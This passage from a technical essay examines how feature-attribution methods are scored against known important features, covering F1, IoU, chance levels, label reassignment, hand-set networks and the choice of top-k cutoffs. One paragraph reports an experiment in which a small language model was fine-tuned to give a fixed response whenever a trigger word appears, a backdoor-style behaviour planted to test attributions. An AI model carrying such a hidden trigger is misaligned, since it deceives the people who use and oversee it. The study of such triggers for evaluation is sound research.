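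The second form comes from substituting *h*/*k* and *h*/*c* into the first. It shows that F1 compares the hits with the average size of the two sets. Intersection over union (IoU), which is common in work on images, divides the hits by the number of features that are in either set:

IoU = *h* / (*k* + *c* − *h*)

| Explanation | Plain average | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
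| B | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

IoU is always F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics rank explanations of a single input in the same order. Their averages over several inputs can disagree, because IoU favours a method that is sometimes perfect over one that is consistently mediocre. Suppose one method has F1 scores of 1 and 0 on two inputs, and another has 0.6 on both. The second method has the higher average F1, 0.60 against 0.50. The first method's IoU scores are 1 and 0, and the second's are both 0.43, so the first has the higher average IoU, 0.50 against 0.43.

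F1 also gives equal weight to wrongly selected and missed features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, point out that whether to prioritise precision or recall depends on which kind of error is worse. A developer searching X-rays for artefacts can check a false alarm in minutes by covering the suspicious region, but may never find a watermark that the explanation missed. That developer should care more about recall, at least until there are too many false alarms to check.

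Neither F1 nor IoU removes the need for a chance level. An explanation that selects everything has *k* = *D* and *h* = *c*, so its F1 is 2*c*/(*D* + *c*) and its IoU is *c*/*D*. Its F1 reaches 0.50 when the known set is a third of all the features, and it keeps rising from there:

| *c*/*D* | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
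| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

If the known set covered 40% of an image, even a uniform map would reach the pass mark of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues set.

For a random selection of *k* features, the expected F1 is 2*kc* / (*D*(*k* + *c*)), which is 0.09 for ten words of the review. It grows with *k* and reaches its maximum, 2*c*/(*D* + *c*), when every feature is selected. This maximum is a stricter baseline than the expected F1 of a random selection with the same *k*. Subtracting it and rescaling, as with the mass share, gives 0 for explanation A, 0.09 for B and 0.74 for C. Unlike dividing by chance, this keeps C well ahead of B.

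Scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 average about 0.5, so a random map has a soft recall of about 0.5, half that of a uniform map. The two maps have the same expected soft precision, so the uniform map should have the higher soft F1 whatever the size of the known set. Zhang and colleagues tested both maps in an experiment where a network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Of the eleven maps they compared, the uniform map ranked second to last on F1 and the random map ranked last. Using only the random map as a baseline therefore makes it slightly too easy for a method to appear informative.

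### Averages, empty selections and signs

An evaluation can combine results from many inputs in more than one way. It can average the precision for each input, or pool all the hits and divide by the total number of selected features. Suppose a method selects one word in one review and is right, then selects 20 words in another review and is right about four. The average precision is 0.6, while the pooled precision is 5/21, or about 0.24. If the important words are the articles, and each review contains eight, recall is 5/16 either way.

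| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| Second review | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Average of the two | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Pooled | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Pooling weights each input's precision by *k*, so the second review counts 20 times as much as the first. It weights recall by *c*, which is the same for both reviews here, so pooled and averaged recall agree. Computing F1 from the averaged precision and averaged recall gives 0.41, higher than the F1 of either review. The best way to avoid this is to compute F1 for each input before averaging. Averaging suits a developer who will read explanations one at a time, because it counts each explanation equally. Ribeiro and colleagues averaged over reviews in their recall test.

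If an explanation selects nothing, its precision is 0/0. Suppose a cautious method selects one correct article in each of ten reviews and nothing in another 90. Its average precision is 1 if the empty selections are left out and 0.10 if they count as 0. Its average recall is 0.0125 either way, which is another reason to report recall. The F1 formula that uses precision and recall is undefined when there are no hits, but the form 2*h*/(*k* + *c*) is 0 as long as the known set isn't empty. If the model ignores its input altogether, the known set is empty, recall is undefined, and the only correct explanation is an empty one.

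Precision and recall can also account for signs. Zhang and colleagues compute them three times: for positive scores against the features that support the prediction, for negative scores against the features that count against it, and for all scores against both groups with signs ignored. In the flu model, sneezing supports the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If an explanation selects both but marks both as support, its precision and recall are 1 when signs are ignored. Only one of the two features it marks as support is correct, so its positive precision is 0.50, while its positive recall is 1. It marks nothing as counting against the diagnosis, so its negative recall is 0 and its negative precision is undefined.

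Methods such as Grad-CAM, which discard negative scores, can't find features that count against a prediction, and this lowers their overall recall. Zhang and colleagues compare such methods only with the positive features, which is fair to the methods. But a good score on the positive features doesn't help a developer who needs to know what counted against a prediction.

### Definitions in recent work

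Taimeskhanov and Garreau define precision and recall for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Their known set contains the features whose weights exceed one threshold in absolute value, and their selected set contains the features whose attribution scores reach another. Neither threshold is fixed in advance, so the same attribution can have different recalls for the same model. For example, if the weights are 5, 1 and 0.01, a weight threshold of 0.1 leaves two features in the known set, and a threshold of 2 leaves one.

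Their formulas for precision and recall over the two sets are the usual ones. But they describe recall in words as the proportion of retrieved features that the model uses, which is precision. They also state a lemma that any attribution with the highest possible precision has the highest possible recall. Explanation B is a counterexample, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125. They argue for the lemma by assuming that maximising *h*/*k* requires making *h* as large as possible, but one hit with no mistakes already makes *h*/*k* equal to 1. An attribution that selects exactly the known set does maximise both, which is probably what they meant.

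They then extend the definitions to networks that behave like a different linear model in each region of the input space. For these networks, they add up the recalls of all the regions without dividing by the number of regions, so the total can be far greater than 1 and isn't comparable between networks with different numbers of regions.

Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, defines precision, recall and F1 in the standard way and applies them to tables of artificial customer and business data. The IMEX method removes each feature in turn, records how much the prediction changes, and divides each change by the total so that the scores add up to 1. A feature counts as selected if its score is at least 1.2 times the score it would have if all features scored equally. With six features, the threshold is 0.20.

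Under this rule, IMEX can't select all six features, because six scores of at least 0.20 would add up to more than 1. But if a model uses all six equally, the correct scores are all 0.167 and IMEX selects none of them. Massi describes the 20% margin as a compromise between sensitivity and selectivity, and leaves the effect of changing it to future work.

Massi compares IMEX with INVASE, a neural network that selects features separately for each input, but reports only F1, with one value per feature instead of one per input. This makes some results hard to interpret. If a feature is never in the known set, it can have no hits, so its F1 is 0 whether the method correctly ignored it every time or wrongly selected it every time. For example, age isn't in the known set when the model predicts a customer's spending on promotions. Both methods score 0 on it, so the scores don't show whether either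 method made a mistake.

For the same prediction, the known set consists of household size, number of purchases and total spending. INVASE has F1 scores of 0, 0 and 1 on these features, and IMEX has 0.46, 0.47 and 0.46. Massi concludes that IMEX appears to recover more of the structure, and its average F1 of 0.46 is higher than INVASE's 0.33. But if the three features are in the known set for every customer, selecting one of them is never a mistake, so an F1 of 0.46 means that IMEX selected that feature for about 30% of customers. In that case, IMEX found an average of 0.9 of the three features per customer, while INVASE found one. The pooled recalls would be 0.30 for IMEX and 0.33 for INVASE, which reverses the ranking.

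Even these recalls might not measure the quality of the explanations. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label when the data are generated from those that influence the model's prediction. Massi takes the known set from the rules that generated the data. In those data, household size has a correlation of 0.98 with spending on promotions, so a model could predict the spending well while making little use of the other two features. An explanation that left them out would then describe the model correctly but have a recall of 1/3.

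## How can anyone know which features a model uses?

Precision, recall and the share of attribution mass are only as trustworthy as the set of features the model is assumed to use. Adding a feature that predicts the label to the data doesn't show that the model uses it, because the model may do well without it. For example, if a developer stamps a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, a network can still learn to recognise tumours and ignore the watermark.

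Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), in which Adebayo and colleagues put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues' network reached high accuracy from the background alone, so they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone and from both together. An attribution that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct.

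### Making the old features useless

Zhou and colleagues' solution is to change the labels as well as the images. For X-rays with two labels, the procedure has two steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability *r*, and flip it otherwise.
2. Change a small part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark if the new label is positive and doing nothing if it is negative.

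After the first step, a model that diagnosed every original image correctly would match the new labels only a fraction *r* of the time. If *r* is below one half, the model does better by predicting the opposite of each diagnosis, which gives an accuracy of 1 − *r*. So without the watermark, no model can have an expected accuracy above max(*r*, 1 − *r*). This cap is 0.8 if *r* is 0.8 or 0.2, and 0.5 if *r* is 0.5. With more than two classes, the experimenter chooses the probability of each new label for each original class, and the cap is the largest of these probabilities.

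The watermark matches the new labels perfectly, so a model that detects it can reach 100% accuracy. A model whose accuracy is above the cap must be using the watermark.

On a finite test set, a model could also beat the cap by luck. If *p*\* is the cap and *N* the number of test images, the probability that a model which ignores the watermark reaches an accuracy of *p* or more is at most

sum from *n* = ⌊*pN*⌋ to *N* of (*N* choose *n*) × (*p*\*)ⁿ × (1 − *p*\*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

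This is the probability of getting at least that many heads from *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*\*. With a cap of 0.5, it is about 6% for 14 correct answers out of 20 and about 1 in 25,000 for 70 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues tested each of their bird classifiers on 200 images and analysed those with over 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, the probability is below 10⁻⁴³. The bound applies to a single model chosen before the test. If someone trains 1,000 models and keeps the best, the bound is 1,000 times larger, but this difference matters only for small test sets.

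The choice of *r* determines what the known set contains. With *r* = 0.5, the original features say nothing about the new label, so the watermark is the only useful evidence. With *r* = 0.8, a network with near-perfect accuracy must use the watermark but may use the lungs too. Zhou and colleagues worked out how the credit for the accuracy would divide under the rule from game theory on which SHAP is based. For *r* of at least 0.5, the watermark's fraction of the credit should be at least

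(2*p* − *r* − 0.5) / (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the model's accuracy. For a perfect model, this is 1 when *r* = 0.5 and 0.7 when *r* = 0.8. A mass share of 0.75 would be a failure in the first case but acceptable in the second.

Even with *r* = 0.5, high accuracy only shows that the other features don't help the model choose the right label, and they may still affect its score. Suppose a network adds 10 to the cancer score if the watermark is present and subtracts 10 if it isn't, then adds or subtracts 1 depending on the shape of the lungs. It never makes a mistake, but the lungs account for 1/11 of the total amount added or subtracted, so a correct attribution of the score could have a mass share of 0.91. Zhou and colleagues regard such distraction as small because it can account for at most the 5% of predictions that are wrong. However, that limit doesn't apply to features that change the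 score without causing errors, as the lungs do here.

### Absence is evidence too

Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A network could use only the top strip and predict negative whenever that strip is empty. A correct explanation of a negative prediction would then highlight the empty top strip. If we had chosen the bottom strip as the known set because the watermark is there, the explanation's mass share on the known set would be 0.

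Zhou and colleagues therefore define the known set as the union of the regions that any possible change could have altered. Here, that means both strips in every image. If only positive images get a watermark, the known set of a negative image still includes the area where a watermark would have been. Because their watermarks appear at a random position inside a rectangle, the known set includes the whole rectangle.

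They criticise two earlier benchmarks for leaving out the other regions. One is from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene and trained two networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance, but did not reduce the second's. Yang and Kim concluded only that the objects matter more to the first network than to the second, which is a weaker but much safer claim than a complete list of important features. They then tested whether attributions reflect this difference.

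Evidence can also leak out of a region. If someone cuts a dog out of a photograph, the hole still has the shape of a dog, so a network can recognise the dog from the background pixels alone. Using the same rectangle for every image avoids this, because its outline doesn't depend on what is inside.

Taking the union ensures that the known set includes every useful feature, but it may also include features the model doesn't use. If the strips are the same size, the network that uses only the top strip uses half of its known set, so a perfect explanation would have a precision and mass share of 1 but a recall of 0.5.

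### Models that use only part of the planted features

Zhang and colleagues argue that this problem affects every test in which researchers design the data and then train a network on them. A network that distinguishes squares from circles with 100% accuracy may use whole squares, straight lines or just corners. They cite the statistician Leo Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

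Zhang and colleagues trained a network on only two images, one per class. The first showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either object was enough to identify the class, and the network classified both images correctly. They then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge-object images correctly but only one of the two central-object images, which is no better than guessing. They concluded that it had completely ignored the central objects.

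The experiment establishes that partial use can happen, but two training images are too few to show how often. The conclusion about this network is also slightly too strong, because the test shows only that the central object wasn't enough on its own. It could still have contributed. Suppose a network computes 5 × edge + 1 × centre − 2, where each object counts as +1 if it is rectangular, −1 if it is round and 0 if it is missing, and predicts the first class when the result is positive. It classifies both full images and both edge-only images correctly. On the central objects alone, it gets −1 and −3, so it predicts the second class both times and is right once. The hypothetical network uses the centre and still produces the results that Zhang and colleagues observed.

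Label reassignment answers only part of the objection. It rules out a network that succeeds by using features outside the region, which is what went wrong with the dogs and birds, but it doesn't show that the network uses every feature inside the region. In the beer reviews, a model that reads only the first article can be as accurate as one that reads all eight. Label reassignment is therefore a good basis for measuring precision and mass share, which require only that the features the model uses lie inside the known set. It isn't enough for measuring recall, which also requires that the model use the whole set.

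Many recent benchmarks use synthetic data without reassigning labels, and assume that the model uses the intended features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the "Where's Waldo?" books. Because the backgrounds don't predict the shape, the paper considers it reasonable to assume that the network's decision regions match the outlined shapes. But a network could probably recognise a triangle from one corner alone. The masks of Arras and colleagues depend on a similar assumption, and Baer acknowledges that synthetic patterns may not reflect the decision boundary a model has learned. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of quality that doesn't require an ideal explanation for comparison.

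### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues' own solution is to set the weights by hand, as they did for the network that counts coloured pixels. The basic component checks whether a whole number *x* is greater than *i*:

[*x* > *i*] = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1))

ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network uses it to compute [*x* > *i*], which is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. To check whether *x* is exactly 5, the network subtracts [*x* > 5] from [*x* > 4]. A pixel's colour consists of three numbers, so a colour detector adds the results of three checks, one for each number, and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The version whose size is reported has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image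 network.

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier out of logical operations. When every neuron's output is limited to between 0 and 1, adding two inputs gives OR, adding them and subtracting 1 gives AND, and subtracting one input from 1 gives NOT. They then worked backwards from the output to find each pixel's influence. In *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) describe a successor system that adds a vision transformer, a network based on attention. They describe many earlier sets of known important features as guesses.

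Attribution methods tested with BEAM highlighted every instance of a concept in an image, even when only some of them contributed to the output. This would be hard to establish for a trained network, because nobody could rule out that it used all the instances. The methods also failed to explain predictions based on the absence of a feature, like the one for the empty strip.

A simpler option is to train a model that people can interpret directly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) discusses taking the correct scores from a logistic regression by multiplying each feature's weight by its value in the input. If an attribution disagrees with these scores, the attribution is wrong, rather than someone's guess about which features the model uses. But researchers developed attribution methods for models that nobody can interpret directly, and a method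 that does well on a simple model may do badly on a complex one.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds by pairing artificial data sets with hand-set networks and training ordinary networks on the same data. Most methods had larger errors on the trained networks. For a network that computes AND, the mean squared error of integrated gradients rose from 0.000 to 0.044. Lee and colleagues expected this because a trained network may not follow the intended rule exactly. The increase could therefore come from the attribution method, the list of correct scores, or both.

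Hand-set weights can also make a method look worse than it is. In one test by Lee and colleagues, some features cancel the effect of others. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set network but 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that their design concentrated the cancellation in a few neurons and pushed the gradients there to zero, whereas training spreads it across many. Zhang and colleagues accordingly say that if a method fails their own test, it can't be relied on for every network of that type, but that passing doesn't show that it can be.

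Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A simple attribution method, which deletes words one at a time, scored only 0.08 on their measure of how much attribution falls on the trigger. They then trained a second version to respond to the trigger more reliably, which weakened its other abilities, and the same method scored 1.00. Since the known important features were also the same, a low score on a planted feature may mean only that the model hasn't learned to use it consistently.

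### Removing parts

Another approach is to train a network normally and then measure which parts it uses. The importance of a part *j* is the difference that its removal makes:

importance of *j* = output for the full input − output without part *j*

As with other deletion tests, the network may never have been trained on inputs with missing parts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth avoided this problem in *FunnyBirds* (2023) by drawing artificial birds with exchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. Their 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, for which every species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct answer, so the network learns to classify incomplete birds. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, they later applied the same idea without artificial birds. They trained on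 images with one patch deleted and checked whether the patches that affect the output most also get the highest attribution.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach in September 2026 to silhouettes of the birds, to time series that trace their outlines, and to tables. Unlike label reassignment, the approach works even if the network is inaccurate, because it measures what the network does rather than what it should do. Their time-series classifier had an F1 of only 0.63, which they argue doesn't affect the test.

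The result depends on how a feature is removed. In their tables, every feature takes one of 101 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step, or 0.01. This keeps the input realistic, but it measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Of the six attribution methods they tested on tables, the gradient came closest to the measured importance, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The next best had 0.78. This is weak evidence that gradients find important features, because the measured importance was itself nearly a gradient. If a feature matters a great deal but the output has levelled off, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input example, the gradient and the measured importance would both be zero.

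Removing one part at a time also misses how parts work together. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do.

### Human annotations

Annotators' marks provide weaker evidence than any of these methods, because nothing ensures that the model uses the marked features. A model that ignores a feature planted by label reassignment would fail the accuracy test, but one that ignores every word the annotators marked may still pass all its tests. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that relies on grammatical quirks correlated with the label, which no annotator would think of marking. In images, an outline of an animal marks all its pixels as equally important, but Brandt and colleagues point out that a network may rely more on the face than on the tail.

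*QUACKIE* (2020) avoids annotation by setting up a text classification task that itself determines which passages are important. This removes the annotators' opinions, but a model may still solve the task without relying on those passages.

Annotations can be useful if someone checks them against the model, for example by hiding the marked object and measuring the effect, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did. The check then provides the evidence. It can show that the marked region matters, but not that everything in the region matters or that nothing outside it does.

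### When the list is wrong

A known set can leave out features that the model uses, include features that it doesn't use, or both. Suppose a model uses eight features equally, and a perfect explanation selects exactly those eight and gives them equal scores.

If the list contains only six of the eight features, the perfect explanation selects eight features and gets six hits. Its recall is 6/6, or 1, but its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, because the two features missing from the list count as mistakes. If the list contains all eight plus four that the model ignores, precision is 1 but recall is 8/12, or 0.67, because the explanation appears to have missed four features.

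Like precision, the mass share falls to 0.75 with the short list and stays at 1 with the long one. If the eight features aren't equally important, the size of the fall depends on how important the missing ones are. The share for a perfect explanation would fall to 0.50 if the two missing features received half of the attribution, but only to 0.98 if they received 2%.

Wrong lists also reward wrong explanations:

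| List | Explanation | Mass share | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of the 8 used | the 8 used (perfect) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 of the 8 used | the 6 listed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The 8 used and 4 unused | the 8 used (perfect) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The 8 used and 4 unused | all 12 listed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The 8 used and 4 unused | only the 4 unused | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

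With either list, an explanation that repeats the list's error gets a higher F1 than the perfect explanation. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the mass share or precision, because an explanation that highlights only features the model doesn't use gets the maximum score on both.

A list can also have the right length and still be wrong. Suppose a model uses eight features, and the list contains six of them and two unused ones. The perfect explanation then has a precision and recall of 0.75, the same as an explanation with two real mistakes scored against a correct list. Correcting for chance doesn't help. With 100 features in all, eight of them listed, and equal attribution to each used feature, the corrected mass share of the perfect explanation is (0.75 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or 0.73.

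For the mass share and precision, listing too many features is usually safer than listing too few, because the extra features never lower the score of a correct explanation. This is another reason to take the union of regions. However, a larger region raises the chance level and makes mistakes inside it harder to detect, so the region should be no larger than necessary.

### Redundant features

Recall is hardest to interpret when several features carry the same information. Explanation B highlights one of the beer review's eight articles, so its recall is 0.125. If the model combines all eight, as assumed in the example, B leaves out most of what the model uses. But if a trained model uses only the first article and B highlights that one, B is a perfect explanation, and its recall is low only because the list of important features includes seven articles the model doesn't use. The model's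 accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because it can be the same in both.

Even knowing the exact computation doesn't fully settle which features a network uses. Consider a network that outputs 1 when at least one of two features is present. When both are present, the removal method gives each an importance of 0, as deletion tests do. SHAP gives each 1/2, because the feature added first gets all the credit and each is first in half of the possible orders. Brandt and colleagues also chose to divide the influence of an OR among its active inputs in their hand-set network. They still found some cases ambiguous, such as a class that requires the absence of a concept containing an OR, and left these out of their test sets.

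Hesse and colleagues deal with redundancy in the birds by listing every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species. They then take the set that an explanation matches best and compute the fraction of it that the explanation highlights. In the beer review, each article is a sufficient set on its own, so explanations A, B and C would all score 1. Another metric is needed to penalise unnecessary highlights.

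The metric Hesse and colleagues use for this can bring the problem back. It counts a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the network's score for the species by less than 5%. If a bird's tail and wings are each enough to identify it, removing either one may lower the score only slightly. An explanation could then be penalised for highlighting the same part that earned it a full score on the other metric.

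Zhou and colleagues require less of selections in the beer reviews, which must include at least one article and ideally include as many as possible. To hold explanations to the stricter standard, an experimenter has to make sure that the model uses every listed feature, for example by planting only one feature per input or by building a network like the colour counter, in which every listed pixel changes the output.

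## How should k be chosen for a top-k explanation?

Even with a reliable known set, the scores of a top-*k* explanation depend on *k*. A small *k* misses important features, and a large *k* includes irrelevant ones. If the known set contains *c* features, precision can't exceed *c*/*k* and recall can't exceed *k*/*c*, so both can reach 1 only when *k* = *c*.

### One ranking at five cutoffs

Suppose another explanation of the beer review ranks all 100 words and puts the eight articles at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 40. The table shows its scores at five values of *k*, with the highest possible score in parentheses.

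| *k* | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.375 (0.375) | 0.55 (0.55) |
| 8 | 5 | 0.625 (1.00) | 0.625 (1.00) | 0.625 (1.00) |
| 13 | 6 | 0.46 (0.62) | 0.75 (1.00) | 0.57 (0.76) |
| 21 | 7 | 0.33 (0.38) | 0.875 (1.00) | 0.48 (0.55) |
| 40 | 8 | 0.20 (0.20) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.33 (0.33) |

At *k* = 3 and *k* = 40, the ranking scores as well as a perfect one would. Its mistakes show up only at the cutoffs in between, most clearly at *k* = 8, where a perfect ranking would score 1 on every metric. Reporting only the precision at *k* = 40 would make the method look poor, although no method could score higher at that cutoff.

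Two other measures avoid choosing a single *k*. The first is the depth needed to find every important feature, which is 40 here and would be 8 for a perfect ranking. The second is average precision, which takes the precision at the rank of each important feature and averages the results:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/5 + 5/8 + 6/13 + 7/21 + 8/40) / 8 = 0.68

If the last article fell from rank 40 to rank 90, the depth would rise from 40 to 90, but average precision would only fall from 0.68 to 0.66. Depth is therefore better for a developer who must not miss anything, and average precision for one who will mostly look at the top of the list.

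### Setting k to the size of the known set

Arras and colleagues set *k* equal to *c*, the number of pixels in the known set. Their relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the *c* highest-scoring pixels that lie in that set. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, at 0.625 for the ranking above. A perfect ranking scores 1 whatever the size of the object, although the chance level is still *c*/*D*.

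Rank accuracy requires the attribution to match the object's whole surface and the mass share does not, although Arras and colleagues write that neither metric does. Suppose a sphere covers 400 pixels and the network recognises its colour from 100 of them. A correct attribution gives those 100 pixels all the mass, so its mass share is 1. The other 300 places in the top 400 go to pixels with a score of zero, most of which will be background in a large image, so the rank accuracy will be close to 0.25.

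The rule also needs information that users don't have. The developer with the X-rays doesn't know how many pixels the network relies on, so rank accuracy measures the quality of the ranking, not of the shortened explanation the developer would see.

### Fixed numbers, percentages and thresholds

Most papers fix *k* in advance. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier work that set *k* to 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11. The value 11 was a quarter of the average sentence length in the data. For images, LIME's software lets the user choose how many patches to highlight but offers no heuristic for choosing, as *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out.

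When *c* varies, a fixed *k* makes the highest possible precision and recall differ between inputs. With *k* = 8, precision can't exceed 0.25 on an input with two important features, and recall can't exceed 0.57 on an input with 14. If half of the inputs are of each kind, the precision of a perfect ranking at *k* = 8 averages only 0.625, the same as that of the flawed ranking of the beer review. It is still fair to compare two methods on the same inputs, but not to compare scores between data sets.

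If *k* is a fixed percentage of the features, it grows with the input. According to Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Pruthi and colleagues chose 10% of the words because they assumed that longer texts contain more important words. That assumption is wrong for many planted features. If the label depends on two planted words, the 10% rule selects two words from a 20-word sentence, so perfect precision is possible. But it selects 20 words from a 200-word review, so precision can't exceed 0.10. Papers also differ in what the percentage refers to. In *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026), *k* is the percentage of features left out, so *k* = 20 selects the top 80%.

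Another option is to select every feature whose score exceeds a threshold. Camburu and colleagues used 0.1, but Kamp and colleagues note that scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences. Suppose the scores add up to 1. If that total is split equally among eight important words, each gets 0.125 and is selected, but if it is split among 12, each gets about 0.083 and none is selected.

Massi's IMEX avoids this because its threshold is 20% above the uniform score, so it falls from 0.06 for 20 features to 0.006 for 200. Massi argues that without a margin, all features would count as equally relevant when their scores are equal. This is a reason for some margin, but 1% would also solve that problem.

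### Keeping a share of the mass

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, describe a rule that adapts to how concentrated the scores are. It sorts the absolute scores from highest to lowest, scales them to add up to 1, and takes the smallest *k* for which the first *k* scores add up to at least a chosen share τ:

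*k*\* = the smallest *k* such that *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ ≥ τ

If an explanation gives each of the eight articles 0.12 and spreads the remaining 0.04 over the other words, τ = 0.90 selects exactly the eight articles. But the rule can be very sensitive to τ. Explanation D has 0.90 of its mass on one article and 0.10 spread over 92 irrelevant words. Raising τ from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the number of selected words from one to 47, only one of which is an article, so precision falls from 1 to 0.02.

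Small changes in the scores can have the same effect. If random sampling lowered the article's score from 0.90 to 0.89 and spread the difference over the same 92 words, τ = 0.90 would select ten words instead of one. Conti and colleagues therefore require the average scores of the first *k* features to add up to clearly more than τ, and those of the first *k* − 1 to clearly less. They then derive a bound on how often *k* changes between runs.

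The proof assumes that the scores vary independently and always add up to 1. These assumptions can both hold only if the scores never vary, because when one score rises, another must fall. The advice to avoid a τ at a jump in the cumulative score still makes sense, but the bound doesn't apply to real methods.

### Counting peaks

Kamp and colleagues propose choosing *k* from the pattern of scores along the sentence. In their 2023 version, *k* is the number of words whose scores are higher than those of both neighbours and above the sentence's average. They tested the rule on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average *k* ranged from 4.5 for a version of SHAP to 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators marked four words on average.

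A k close to the number of words people mark is evidence only of plausibility, since the model may use more or fewer words. The rule also can't select two neighbouring words. If a model relies on the phrase "not good", only one of the two words can be a peak, so recall can't exceed 0.5. Kamp and colleagues intend this, because they treat neighbouring words as part of one signal, but it doesn't suit a known set that lists single words.

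In 2024, Kamp and colleagues compared minimum heights for a peak. Requiring a score two standard deviations above the average gave integrated gradients a mean *k* of 0.64, so it selected nothing in at least 36% of the texts. To check for chance agreement, they shuffled each method's scores within a text, selected words from the shuffled scores by the same rule, and measured how well the two selections agreed, on a scale from 0.5 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). With the original threshold, the words selected by integrated gradients agreed with those selected from its shuffled scores at 0.60, and with those selected by the other methods at 0.58 to 0.59. Much of the apparent agreement between methods therefore came from selecting many words. Averaging only the positive scores gave a threshold that passed the check for all six methods, with a mean *k* between 3.3 and 4.6.

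### Using every cutoff

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every *k* from 1 to *D*. For the beer review's ranking, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.375, then falls to 0.20 by the time recall reaches 1. The area under the curve summarises the whole ranking in one number, and average precision is one way to compute it.

A random ranking has an expected precision of *c*/*D* at every cutoff, so people usually take *c*/*D* as the chance level for the area. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* applies the same chance correction as for the mass share, which makes it possible to compare series in which the planted pattern fills 20% and 40% of the time steps. For short inputs, though, *c*/*D* is slightly too low. The expected average precision of a random ranking is

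(1/*D*) × [*H* + (*D* − *H*) × (*c* − 1)/(*D* − 1)]

where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*D*. For the beer review this is 0.12 instead of 0.08, because an early lucky hit counts for a lot. With one important word out of 20, it is 0.18 instead of 0.05.

The area also depends on how one connects the points. For the ranking above, average precision gives 0.68, joining all 100 points with straight lines gives 0.66, and joining only the points where a new article appears gives 0.73. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers may therefore come only from how the area was calculated.

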